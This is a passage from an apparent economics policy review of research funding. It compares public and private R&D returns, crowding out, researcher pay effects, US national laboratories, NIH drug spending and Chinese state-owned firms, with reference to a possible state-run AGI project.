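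Employment, capital and value added in those counties' space industries grew by 35 to 50% relative to industries and counties that lacked the technology. But those industries did not become noticeably more productive, and neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties gained. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

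The published result is much less favourable to NASA than the one in Kantor and Whalley's July 2023 draft, where they calculated that each dollar of NASA spending added about $1.60, in line with other government spending. They found no local gain in productivity from NASA's technology in either version.

The county finding is compatible with the national data, in which increases in NASA's budget alone raise TFP by about as much as increases in nondefence research as a whole, because the two studies measure different things. Comparing counties is a poor way to detect knowledge that spreads through journals and engineers to the whole country, because every county gains. Kantor and Whalley also noted in 2023 that they left out NASA's own laboratories, its spending at universities, and any gains outside manufacturing. National data include such gains, but they also include the effects of everything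 else that happened to the American economy in the 1960s. The county study therefore has the more convincing comparison group, though it measures fewer of the benefits.

I would not expect the missing pieces to rescue a large local effect, but they could hold much of the national one.

Kantor's explanation, in the American Economic Association podcast episode *Technological spillovers* (2025), is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. NASA's work was civilian and much more open than weapons research, so if he is right, openness alone does not produce large spillovers.

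The county results also give little support to the idea that gains from big government projects take longer than 15 years to appear. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two decades after the moon landing, the effects were not much bigger than in the 1960s and 1970s. Whalley concludes that people should value such a programme by what its mission is worth to them. AGI might be worth a great deal because, unlike a moon rocket, the finished product could be used by companies in every industry if the government let them.

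### Public and private returns side by side

Fieldhouse and Mertens compare their result with two others. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used changes in federal and state tax incentives to estimate the gross social return on private research by American firms, and found 55%. Jones and Summers (2022) used economy-wide figures to calculate a return of 67% on all American research, public and private. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that estimates of this kind cannot show whether government funding yields a higher or lower return than the average, because they cover all research together.

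It can still serve as a check. Private research made up 55% of American research spending over the period, defence research 24% and other government research 21%. If defence research returns nothing and other government research returns 171%, private research must return (67 − 0.21 × 171)/0.55, or about 56%, for the total to come to 67%. Bloom and colleagues found almost exactly the same return on private research.

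The same figures imply a return of about 80% (0.21 × 171/0.45) for public research as a whole, a number Fieldhouse and Mertens do not report.

| Research | Gross social return | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public, nondefence | 171% | Budget changes, 1948–2021 |
| Private | 55% | Changes in tax incentives |
| All research | 67% | Calculation for the whole economy |
| Private, implied | 56% | Assumes that defence research returns nothing |
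| All public, implied | 80% | Same assumption |

The claim that public research returns three times as much as private research holds only if one leaves out defence, which was more than half of public research. If defence research is included and assumed to return nothing, the ratio is about 1.4. The match with Bloom and colleagues also depends on that assumption. If defence research returned 50%, the total would imply a return of only about 35% on private research.

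Even with defence excluded, public and private research differ in type. Basic research makes up 34% of federal nondefence R&D spending and 6% of private R&D spending. If returns depended only on the type of research and not on who paid for it, basic research would have to return about 444% a year and everything else about 30% to produce the averages of 171% for public research and 55% for private. A return of 444% is hard to believe, so the mix probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But if basic research returned 200% and everything else 46%, the private average would still be 55% and the public average would be about 98%. The difference in mix would then account for more than a third of the gap. Some of the rest could be explained by wider sharing of results, or by progress that would have happened anyway but was attributed to budgets in the estimate.

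The return on research also depends on how scarce research capital is. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that studies of private research often find elasticities similar to theirs but lower returns, because companies hold more research capital relative to their output. Business research capital has grown from about 1% of GDP just after the war to almost 15%, while nondefence public research capital has averaged 3.9%. If a government doubled that public stock and the elasticity stayed the same, the return on another dollar would fall by roughly half. A return estimated from budgets of the usual size is therefore a poor guide to the return on a sudden and very large programme, even one that did the same kind of research.

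## Testing whether public money displaces private research

Public research adds less than its return suggests if the money replaces research that companies would have funded anyway. Suppose a government adds $100 million to its research budget. If companies then cut their own research by $100 million, the country does no more research than before. If they cut $40 million, total research rises by $60 million, which is partial crowding out. If they add $30 million, total research rises by $130 million, which is crowding in.

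Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each dollar of nondefence public R&D led companies to spend up to 20 cents more on their own R&D, but that figure is an average across programmes as different as space rockets and cancer research. Judging a particular programme requires knowing what makes companies raise or cut their own spending in response.

### Why companies might do less research, or more

Suppose the air force sets aside $100 million to develop a turbine blade that withstands more heat. If an engine maker was already planning to develop one, it could win the contract and avoid spending its own money. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, point out that officials have a reason to choose such projects when their agency needs a high success rate, because the safest choices are often projects that companies would have funded.

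Public money can also bid up the price of what research needs. Only so many metallurgists understand turbine blades, and if the air force's contractor offers them more, other companies that employ metallurgists have to raise pay or manage with fewer. The same applies to test facilities and special materials.

Public research can compete with private research too. If a government laboratory develops the blade and licenses it to a start-up, established engine makers earn less from any blade they develop themselves. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, note that even before the results are in, companies may drop long-term projects because they expect to use the government's findings later, or leave a field because they expect competitors to use them.

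Other effects encourage private research. The contractor may reuse a test rig built for the military blade on civil engines, so that a civil project that could not have paid for the rig becomes profitable. Spillovers may prompt other companies to do more research so they can understand and apply what the contractor learned. Students who train on the project may later work for companies. Engine makers may take the contract as a sign that the air force intends to buy engines, and spend their own money to win the order. The contract may also let a firm that is short of cash start work it could not otherwise afford.

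Most studies measure the net result of several of these effects, which is one reason their answers vary so much.

### Why the older studies disagreed

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results from 35 years of research. For each level, the table shows how many sets of results there were and how many found net displacement.

| Level of the data | All | American data only | Other countries |
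|---|---|---|---|
| Firms or parts of firms | 9 of 19 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 |
| Industries or whole economies | 2 of 14 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 11 of 33 | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 |

Studies of firms often find displacement, but studies of whole industries or countries rarely do. Perhaps knowledge spreads from the firm that gets the money to others in its industry, and only the wider studies capture the resulting gains. But David and colleagues give two less encouraging explanations. A breakthrough such as gene splicing attracts public and private money to the same industry, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other. And when public money pushes up researchers' pay across the country, companies spend more on research without necessarily doing more of it.

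Their main complaint is that economists had rarely said what experiment they had in mind. A government could raise every agency's budget at once, give one firm a contract that its rival doesn't get, or move money from contracts to university grants. Companies would respond differently to each, yet researchers reported all the results as answers to a single question. Wallsten, for example, studied grants to small businesses and found that a public dollar displaced a private dollar. Robson studied basic research across the American economy from 1956 to 1988 and found that a public dollar attracted a private one.

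The choice of sample can also change the answer within a single study. In 1957 Blank and Stigler compared 1,564 American manufacturers and found that those with government contracts had fewer scientists on privately funded work, relative to their size. The difference almost vanished when they looked only at firms that did some research, and it reversed among firms with more than 5,000 employees.

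In *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment*, Becker reviews the later literature and reports that recent studies typically find that subsidies stimulate private research, whereas earlier ones often found that they displaced it. Better methods may explain some of this change, since economists now more often compare subsidised firms with similar firms that received nothing. The programmes have also changed. Much of the older American evidence comes from between about 1950 and 1975, when defence and space contracts made up much of the work the government paid companies to do. The older results may therefore still be right about the programmes they covered.

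Becker also cites Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, who found that, in OECD countries, companies' response grows with the subsidy up to a point, then shrinks and eventually turns negative. If that pattern holds generally, a straight line fitted to modest subsidies will overestimate the effect of very large ones.

### Grants to small businesses

Under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, American agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. Wallsten's 2000 study found that the grants displaced the winners' own research spending dollar for dollar, because officials had chosen firms that were going to do the research anyway.

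In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten argues that the government should reward officials for choosing projects that benefit society, but not for funding projects that firms would undertake without help. He concedes that this would be hard to do. Officials can't observe what a firm would have done without a grant.

Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of the same programme at the Department of Energy found much more favourable results. Officials there rank applicants, and Howell used the rankings to compare firms that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patenting and revenue. The effects were larger for firms that were short of money. Howell argues that the grants helped by paying for prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked.

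The two results conflict less than they seem to because Wallsten measured firms' research spending, while Howell measured outside investment in the firms and their later performance. A firm could cut its own research spending by a dollar in the year of the grant and still raise more capital two years later because of the prototype.

The findings may also apply to different firms. Howell's comparison is more convincing because winners and losers near the cut-off are much alike. But the applicants that officials rank highest may have the best commercial prospects, and such firms are the most likely to go ahead without a grant. A programme could therefore greatly help the firms that barely qualify while wasting money on the strongest ones.

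Howell's results for cash-short start-ups are a poor guide to large AI companies, because a company that can already raise billions gains little from a grant that reassures investors.

### Defence money inside companies

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, have the best evidence on government-funded research that companies carry out. A correlation between public and private spending could mislead in either direction, because governments may favour thriving industries or try to rescue struggling ones. So they use defence research as an instrumental variable, since it rises and falls with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government. After September 2001, for instance, American defence research grew quickly, and aerospace gained far more from it than textiles did. They use the country's total defence research spending and each industry's usual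 share of it to predict how much the industry gains, and they use only this predicted part in their analysis.

In "The Intellectual Spoils of War?", Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen find that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10%, privately funded research in the same industry rises by 5 to 6%. The industry data cover 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. In a separate analysis of about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015, a 10% rise in a firm's subsidies raises its own research by only 1.2%.

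In the 2019 working-paper version, Moretti and colleagues convert these percentages into money. At average levels of spending, a public dollar brings in $6 of private research across the OECD, and a public euro brings in €0.85 at the French firms. The $6 figure is easy to misuse because the amount per public dollar, like a rate of return, depends on how much companies and the government already spend. In American aerospace in 2002, companies spent $5.3 billion of their own money on research and the government paid them for another $4.3 billion. With the main elasticity of 0.518, an extra public dollar would bring in 0.518 × 5.3/4.3, or about 64 cents, of private research.

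Their figures for the United States as a whole fall between the two. They calculate that $11.3 billion of direct grants would raise total research by $30.7 billion, or $1.70 of additional private research per public dollar. All these estimates are imprecise because the 95% confidence interval around the elasticity runs from about 0.12 to 0.92.

Military orders may also rise when defence research does. An aircraft maker that expected to sell more military planes after 2001 had a reason to do more research even if the government paid for none of it. In an earlier study, Lichtenberg accounted for the fact that sales to the American government involve more research than other sales, and found that public research then had no additional effect. Moretti and colleagues tested whether orders explained their result by looking at military pay and purchases, excluding research. Neither was related to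 companies' research spending, so expected orders probably don't explain most of the result.

A harder problem is that defence budgets vary mostly between countries and years. When Moretti and colleagues compared only industries in the same country and year, the instrument became too weak to use. They adjust for national trends, economic growth, business taxes and the party in power, but something else that affects private research could have changed at the same time as a country's defence budget.

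The result also applies only to public money that companies spend. In the same data, public research money for universities and government laboratories had no significant effect on companies' spending. If a government paid existing AI labs to do more research, the labs might therefore add money of their own, but this study gives no reason to expect companies to spend more in response to a project in a government laboratory.

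Research staff numbers in the affected industries rose by more than pay did, which suggests that an industry can recruit from elsewhere. This evidence is mostly simple correlations, because estimates based on defence budgets are too imprecise for the OECD industries. And if an aerospace company hires engineers from a car maker, the study counts the gain in aerospace but not the car maker's loss.

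Moretti and colleagues then estimate whether the extra research makes companies more productive. If an industry's predicted defence research rises by an amount equal to 1% of its value added, its productivity grows by 1.06% a year instead of 0.98%. The result matters because companies sometimes relabel ordinary spending as research to qualify for support, and relabelling would not raise productivity.

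The effect is small, though. American defence research rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, and they estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to the country's yearly productivity growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting effect of defence research in national data, but their estimates are far too imprecise to detect a gain that small, so the two studies don't conflict.

When one country's government funds more research in an industry, companies in that industry in similar countries also do more. More private research in one country does not have this effect abroad, and in some estimates it discourages foreign companies from doing research. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because governments require publication or support more basic work. Whatever the reason, some of the research that government funding encourages will take place in other countries.

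### Public science as a supplier and a competitor

Universities give companies knowledge, trained people and inventions. The best evidence that knowledge attracts private research comes from medicine. In a study that David and colleagues describe, Toole divided medicines into seven classes and followed public and private research in each for 15 years. He found that a 10% increase in the stock of public basic research led drug companies to do about 5% more research six to eight years later. The long delay supports his conclusion that public research caused the increase, because a breakthrough that attracted public and private money at once would have raised both in the same year.

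France provides a test outside medicine. In 2010 and 2011 the French government chose groups of academic laboratories for extra funding under LabEx, a programme worth €1.5 billion according to *LabEx project*, by the French policy institute IPP. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that were more and less exposed to the new money, based on how close their work was to the winning laboratories' science. It estimates that each euro for the laboratories led companies to spend another €0.81 on research, and that the average quality of the companies' patents also rose.

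In the 2022 version of the study, the most exposed quarter of firms increased their research by 20% relative to the least exposed quarter. Bergeaud and colleagues attribute this mainly to contracts between companies and the laboratories, and less to informal contacts or researchers moving to companies. So the money seems to have worked through direct dealings, and a company that only read the published papers might have gained much less.

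In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the United States, and a second, much less welcome one. They studied American listed companies that did research between 1980 and 2015. They used changes in agencies' budgets caused by the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set them. As in Dyèvre's study, a company's exposure to each agency's budget depends on the company's field. This let them estimate separately how companies respond to university publications, patents and PhD graduates.

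The table shows what follows when the university output relevant to a company rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely something varies.

| University output | Company's patents | Company's scientific papers | Scientists it employs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Publications | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

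University patents also reduce companies' profits. If companies were mainly buying university inventions because these cost less than developing their own, profits should have risen. Arora and colleagues therefore think university inventions mostly compete with established companies' own, probably through start-ups that bring them to market. Companies at the technological frontier suffer less from this competition and gain more from PhD graduates.

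Start-ups are private companies too, so the losses at established companies overstate the total loss of private research. But companies with more than 1,000 employees do about 80% of American business research, so start-ups would need to grow a great deal to make up for a large fall in research at those companies. A standard deviation is hard to convert into a sum of money, so these figures can't be compared with the French €0.81.

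The life sciences are an exception, since public science encourages corporate research more there than in other industries. Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from medicine, which supplies much of the favourable evidence. The journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, again finds that university science affects companies mainly through PhD graduates and university patents. *Management Science* has accepted the paper, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2026).

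If these results carry over to AI, a state project would affect private labs mainly through the people it trained and the products it released. Keeping its methods secret would hurt the labs little if they learn little from publications. If the state offered its AI to the public cheaply, it would take customers from the labs, which would weaken their incentive to invest.

### When researchers are scarce

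Comparing firms that received public money with firms that didn't can hide the effect of scarcity. If a public programme raises the pay of every metallurgist in the country, costs go up for both groups. Comparing counties similarly hides the effect of knowledge that spreads nationwide.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American pay data to test whether federal research spending raises researchers' pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of qualified people changes slowly, so he expected much of any budget increase to go into higher pay. According to David and Hall, his figures for 1968 to 1994 imply that a 10% rise in federal research spending raises scientists' and engineers' pay by 2.2% in the short run, and they infer a rise of about 1% over several years.

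Pay rose most in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the study, reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. This difference supports Goolsbee's explanation, because a booming economy would probably have raised those engineers' pay too.

David and Hall set out the consequences in a model with three equations:

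L = L_P + L_G

G = w × L_G

w = f(L_P)

L is the number of researchers, which is fixed in the short run. The state spends its budget G on researchers at wage w, so it employs L_G = G/w of them. Companies employ the remaining L_P, and the wage equals the value to them of the last researcher they employ, f(L_P). This value is higher when companies have fewer researchers, because they drop their least promising projects first. An increase in G therefore raises the wage and reduces the number of researchers at companies.

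Suppose a country has 100,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, and research has no other costs. The state employs 30,000 of them for $6 billion a year, and private labs employ 70,000 for $14 billion. The state then raises its budget by 10%, to $6.6 billion, while private budgets stay the same. Now $20.6 billion pays for the same 100,000 people, so pay rises by 3%, to $206,000.

The state's real gain is 1.10/1.03 − 1, or 6.8%, which brings its workforce to about 32,040 researchers. The private labs' real loss is 1 − 1/1.03, or 2.9%, which leaves them with about 67,960. About 2,040 researchers have moved from the labs to the state. The country spends $600 million more and does no more research, unless those researchers are more productive in their new jobs.

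Spending figures alone would not show this, because private labs still spend $14 billion. Assuming that a 10% larger budget buys 10% more public research would overstate the gain by 47%, since the actual gain is 6.8%. With Goolsbee's pay rise of 2.2%, the overstatement would be 31%. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

In the example, the state's research rises by 10% relative to the private labs' (1.068/0.971) however much pay goes up, because both sides pay the higher rate. Higher pay makes the state's progress slower than its budget suggests, but it also slows the labs. Displacement can therefore help a state project get ahead in a race with private labs, even when it is a loss for the country.

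The numbers change if research has costs other than salaries. Becker cites an estimate that salaries make up 60% of research budgets. If other prices stay the same, a 3% pay rise then raises costs by 1.8%, so the state gains 8.1% and private labs lose 1.8%. But if equipment is also scarce, as advanced chips could be for an AI project, its price would rise too.

Private research spending can rise even when companies do less research, if they value their researchers so highly that they pay much more to keep most of them. With Goolsbee's short-run figure, David and Hall's model predicts this wherever the government accounts for less than about 22% of research. The American federal government now pays for 19%. At that share, a 10% increase in the federal research budget would leave companies with about 1.8% fewer researchers but raise their research spending by about 0.4%, which a study of spending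 would report as crowding in. The exact figures are doubtful because Goolsbee's data come from a time when the government paid for 36% to 60% of American research, and pay probably responds less to federal budgets now. But the same effect may help explain why studies of whole industries and countries so rarely find displacement.

Companies can still gain overall if public research makes their remaining staff more productive. In the worked example, private labs would achieve as much as before if new public knowledge made each researcher 3% more productive. David and Hall also find that moving public money from contract work to basic research, with the total unchanged, increases private research. Companies gain from the knowledge, and the state doesn't hire more people to produce it.

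Over a longer period, higher pay attracts students and immigrants into research. David and Hall estimate how strong that response must be before a bigger public budget increases the number of researchers at companies. For each 1% rise in pay, the total number of researchers must grow by more than nine times the government's share of them, which is 1.7% at a share of 19% and 3.2% at a share of 36%. They describe these calculations as conjectural, but the requirement is demanding. Growth well below that level would still reduce displacement.

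The benefit to companies may also arrive late. Large programmes such as Apollo and the "Star Wars" missile defence project drew people into science and engineering, and when the budgets shrank, many of them became available to companies. A study that covers only the years of expansion would find displacement, even if following the researchers through their careers might show the opposite. Governments can move scientists quickly in a war. Otherwise, according to David and Hall, immigration is the main way to get more of them at short notice.

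Displacement is sometimes beneficial. Companies competing to make the same discovery may duplicate each other's work, and a researcher who leaves to study a neglected problem could do more good. David and Hall find little evidence that companies do too much research overall. They add that for displacement to help, a government would have to identify the overcrowded fields and do the work at least as well as the companies.

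### A checklist for judging a programme

Most programmes will have some features that displace private research and others that attract it. How fast a programme expands often determines which effects appear first. If its budget doubles in two years but training a specialist or building a factory takes five, the programme has to take people and equipment from other users for at least three years. During those years, a state-run AGI effort that grew fast, worked in secret and recruited from existing labs would have most of the features in the middle column.

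| What to check | Displacement is likelier if | Attraction is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen without the money | A company would pay for the same work | Companies could not profit from the work or cannot raise the money |
| Size of the subsidy | It is so large that the company can withdraw its own money | It is moderate and the company still has to contribute |
| Supply of people | Few have the skills and training takes years | People can come from other fields or from abroad |
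| Supply of equipment | Suppliers are at full capacity and slow to expand | Suppliers can expand in time, or companies can share public facilities |
| Growth of the budget | It grows faster than the supply of people and equipment | It grows gradually, so students and suppliers can prepare |
| The state's share of researchers in the field | It is large | It is small |
| Type of work | Development in a field where companies already compete | Basic research and training |
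| Use of the results | The state or its licensees sell a rival product | Companies work with the researchers and can hire them later |
| Future orders | The state will make the product itself | Companies expect the state to buy from them |

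## Comparing government laboratories and state-owned firms with private ones

A state-run AGI effort could be carried out by a government laboratory, such as Livermore, or by a state-owned enterprise, meaning a company in which the state holds a controlling stake. Studies that compare research by who funds it are little help in judging either, because so much public money goes to other organisations. Fewer studies compare research by who performs it, and very few of those compare a government laboratory with a company doing the same job. Economists have mostly compared government laboratories with universities, and state-owned companies with private ones.

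### American national laboratories after the reforms of the 1980s

Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing public R&D*, studied 23 laboratories owned by the US Department of Energy, including Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Universities, companies and other bodies run them under contract. Before 1980 the government seldom let these contractors own patents and almost never gave one company the exclusive right to use an invention. The Justice Department had argued in 1947 that the public should not have to pay a private monopoly for technology it had already financed. But a company may be unwilling to spend heavily to develop an invention if its rivals can get the same licence.

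Between 1980 and 1989, Congress required every federal laboratory to transfer technology to industry, allowed more exclusive licences, and let laboratories sign joint research agreements with companies. The Department of Energy was slow to respond, so Jaffe and Lerner look for a change starting in 1987.

The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, while their research spending fell from $5.0 billion to $4.3 billion in 1995 dollars. Patents per billion dollars therefore rose from about 40 to about 105. Universities had been well ahead in the early 1980s, but the laboratories had caught up by 1993. Jaffe and Lerner compared each laboratory with its own past and put patenting after 1986 about 50% higher than before, though their coefficient of 0.51 on the logarithm of patents strictly implies about 67%.

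A laboratory can raise its patent count by patenting weaker inventions. Universities seem to have done this in the 1980s, since their newer patents were cited less often by later patents than their older ones were. At the government laboratories, citations per patent held steady or rose slightly, although they had started a little below the average for similar patents.

Data on licences and reports of new inventions go back further than the patent data, and they make the reforms look less impressive. This table shows rates per billion 1995 dollars of research funded by the Department of Energy and its predecessors, because no other spending series goes back far enough.

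| Year | Inventions reported | Exclusive licences | Non-exclusive licences | Inventions per $ billion | Licences per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,420 | 0 | 127 | 418 | 37 |
| 1976 | 1,533 | 1 | 31 | 438 | 9 |
| 1987 | 857 | 14 | 23 | 195 | 8 |
| 1996 | 1,886 | 82 | 662 | 608 | 240 |

The rate of reported inventions tripled between 1987 and 1996, but the 1996 rate was only about 45% above the 1970 rate, so some of the improvement was a recovery from an unusually low starting point. Licences per dollar rose far above any earlier level, then fell by about two thirds in 1997.

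The laboratories also earned little from their licences. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent less than 12% as much on research as the thirteen leading laboratories combined, but it earned $21.2 million from licences in 1997 while they earned $7.5 million, a difference of more than 23 times per research dollar. However, the laboratories had started licensing late, and licence income can arrive a decade after the licence.

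None of this evidence compares laboratories with companies. Even the parity with universities is less impressive than it sounds, because two thirds of university research was basic, against a little over 40% at federal centres of this kind, and basic research leads to fewer patents. But the biggest laboratories existed mainly to design nuclear weapons, and a patent count doesn't measure how well they did that. Jaffe and Lerner leave open whether the drive to patent distracted researchers from their main work. Managers at Livermore came to believe that the laboratory's nearly 200 joint projects with companies, most of them small, had done so.

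Laboratories that worked in more fields tended to have fewer patents and fewer citations per patent. A weapons laboratory that added AGI to its missions would be diversifying in the same way. But the sample is small, and Jaffe and Lerner could not establish the direction of causation.

### What companies gain from working with a laboratory

A government laboratory may be more useful to industry as a partner than as a source of patents. Adams, Chiang and Jensen (2003), in *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research*, studied 220 laboratories owned by 115 firms that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment or motor vehicles. Some had signed a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a company and a federal laboratory share the work and cost of a project.

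In the 2000 version of the study, Adams and colleagues find that company laboratories with an agreement patent more and spend more company money on research. Laboratories without an agreement patent about as much as before, and only their government-funded research increases. This fits Moretti and colleagues' finding that public money spent in government laboratories has no significant effect on company spending, since much of that money supports work that involves no company. It also resembles the French result, in which companies gained mainly through contracts with the laboratories.

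Part of the difference may come from which companies seek partners. A chemical company that has already decided to expand its catalyst research, for example, has more reason to seek a partner, and it would have patented more even without one.

Private firms can contribute large sums to research at government laboratories. Advanced Micro Devices, Intel and Motorola provided $250 million over three years for Livermore and two other laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits on chips. Chipmakers now use the technique for their most advanced processors. A state AGI laboratory that kept its work secret could sign few such agreements.

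### Research by performer across countries

*From R&D to Productivity Growth* (Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2003) compared research by companies with research by government laboratories and universities in 16 OECD countries from 1980 to 1998. In the long run, a 1% increase in research capital raised TFP by 0.13% for business research and 0.17% for public research.

The elasticities for business research (0.13) and public research (0.17) measure different things. The 0.13, like Griliches's "excess" return, covers only what business research yields beyond its normal cost. That cost was about 2% of GDP, so the full elasticity is nearer 0.15. The 0.17 needs little adjustment, because companies don't pay for most of what they gain from public research.

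Comparing returns per dollar requires dividing each elasticity by its sector's share of the research stock. According to *Estimating the Returns to Public R&D Investments*, government and higher education accounted for about 30% of OECD research spending between 2010 and 2013. If the research stocks were split the same way, the ratio of public to business returns would be (0.17/0.30)/(0.15/0.70), or about 2.6. This is only a rough guide, because the spending share comes from a later period and a larger group of countries than the elasticities.

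Even so, a ratio of 2.6 would be weak support for government laboratories, because the public figure includes universities. Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie find that public research raises productivity more in countries where universities do more of it and government laboratories do less. The effect is smaller where defence takes a larger share of the public research budget. They point out that much of government laboratories' work serves health, the environment or defence, and that its benefits are largely absent from productivity statistics.

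They also suggest that funding may be part of the reason. Universities compete for much of their money project by project, while laboratories usually receive a budget for the whole institution, so a laboratory can more easily stay in a field that has stopped producing results. This is a conjecture that they say would need case studies to check, but it fits their finding that the effect of public research shrank over the period while that of business research grew. They think public institutions may have been slow to move into information technology. A similar delay would harm an AGI project, whose methods might change several times before it finished.

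Public research also raises productivity more in countries where companies do more research of their own, so the 0.17 figure partly reflects the companies' work.

### Why cost per drug does not measure efficiency

Medicine seems to offer a simple comparison, since the state and companies both pay for research on new drugs, and regulators record each approval. Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, examined 356 drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2019. They searched for papers on each drug and on its target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, and added up the NIH grants that funded the research in those papers.

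The NIH spent an average of $1.44 billion before the first drug for a new target was approved. A separate study estimated that companies spent $374 million per drug, excluding drugs that failed. The ratio suggests that companies are almost four times as efficient.

But 83% of the NIH money went into basic research on targets, and one target leads to 2.85 drugs on average. Galkina Cleary and colleagues therefore also divide the cost of basic research among those drugs:

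1,344.6/2.85 + 51.8 + 75.4 = 599.0

The terms are, in order and in millions of dollars, basic research, applied research on the drug, and trials of drugs that failed. Companies spend an average of $1.5 billion, according to another study that includes failed drugs. On these figures, the NIH looks 2.5 times as efficient as the companies.

Both ratios are meaningless as measures of efficiency, because public and private money paid for different stages of the same drugs. Zhou, Jackson and Ledley (2023), in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, found that the NIH spent about a quarter as much as companies on early trials of safety and dosage, and about 4% as much on the large final trials, which cost the most. Companies sponsored 99.4% of the approved drugs, and NIH money had supported research behind nearly all of them. The two costs should be added together, because without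 the public research, companies would have had to do it themselves or go without the drugs.

The choice of interest rate can also change the ranking. Companies' costs often include interest at 10.5% a year, to reflect what investors could have earned elsewhere, while economists usually apply 3% or 7% to government spending. At 10.5%, the NIH's $1.44 billion becomes $2.96 billion, because interest builds up over the many years between basic research and approval.

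This also compares funders, so even a fair ratio would not show whether government laboratories are more efficient than companies. Output per dollar is similarly hard to judge for a company that builds an AI model from published research, because its own spending excludes what others paid to develop the methods it uses.

### State-owned and private firms in China

China is the best place to compare state-owned and private companies, because it has many of both in the same industries. Wei, Xie and Zhang (2017), in *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"*, matched Chinese patents to a survey of industrial firms. The table gives patents per million yuan of research spending in 2005–07, calculated from their totals. Firms are sorted by sales into five groups, each with the same number of firms.

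| Firms by sales | Private | State-owned | Private ÷ state-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.3 |
| Second fifth | 1.49 | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| Middle fifth | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Largest fifth | 0.45 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| All firms | 0.51 | 0.19 | 2.7 |

The mix of firm sizes explains only about a seventh of the gap in patents per yuan. Large firms get fewer patents per yuan than small ones, and 98% of state firms' research took place in the largest fifth of firms, but private firms' research was concentrated there too. If private firms had spread their spending across the five size groups as state firms did, they would still have produced 0.46 patents per million yuan. Size may explain more of the gap if the state firms in the top group were much larger than the private ones, which we can't tell from the totals.

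The gap between private and state firms is smaller when the measure is output. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, describes a study by three economists of Chinese firms between 2001 and 2011. Private firms gained 0.16 yuan of output for each yuan of research, and state firms gained 0.12, so private firms led by a third instead of by a factor of 2.7. If these are yearly gross returns, and research loses 15% of its value each year, private firms barely covered that loss and state firms did not.

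Together, the two sets of figures imply that state firms had about twice as much extra output per patent as private firms. A million yuan of research gave a private firm 160,000 yuan of extra output and 0.51 patents, or about 316,000 yuan per patent. The same calculation gives 640,000 yuan for state firms. This is only an illustration, because the samples and years differ, but it shows how state firms could do better than private ones in a study of output per patent, even though private firms did better in both original studies.

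The quality of the patents could explain much of the difference. China grants patents for inventions, for utility models, which are often small improvements, and for designs. In 2005 only a quarter of the patents it granted were for inventions. If 20% of private firms' patents were for inventions, state firms would have matched them in invention patents per yuan if 54% of their own patents had been for inventions. Jing Cai, an economist at the University of Maryland, asks in *Comments on "From 'Made in China' to 'Innovated in China'"* (2017) whether patents grew because firms innovated more or because they became more willing to apply. If private firms were more willing to apply than state firms, the table overstates private firms' lead.

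A larger share of state firms than private ones have at least one patent, but Wei and colleagues consider this a misleading sign of innovation because state firms are larger and receive more subsidies. *A Study of the R&D Efficiency and Productivity of Chinese Firms* remarks that casual observation gives no compelling evidence that state ownership harms research. However, that kind of observation would count a firm with one patent as a success regardless of its budget.

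The scoring method also affects the comparison. *R&D Efficiency in China* (Boylston, 2013), a student thesis at Lund University, applied data envelopment analysis to China's high-technology industries. This method finds the firms or industries that get the most output from their inputs and scores the others by how far they fall short. If it assumes constant returns to scale, a firm with ten times the research budget of another needs ten times the patents to get the same score. If it allows variable returns, it compares each firm mainly with others of similar size, and a large state-owned firm can get a perfect score simply because it has no private rival of its size.

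The level of government that owns a firm may matter too. Local governments own most small and medium-sized state firms, which receive about three to four times as much in subsidies, relative to sales, as private firms of the same size. The largest state-owned firms receive slightly less relative to sales than the largest private ones. Yet the gap in patents is widest among the largest firms, which suggests that subsidies are not its main cause. The figures do not separate central from local ownership, so they cannot show how centrally owned firms compare with private ones.

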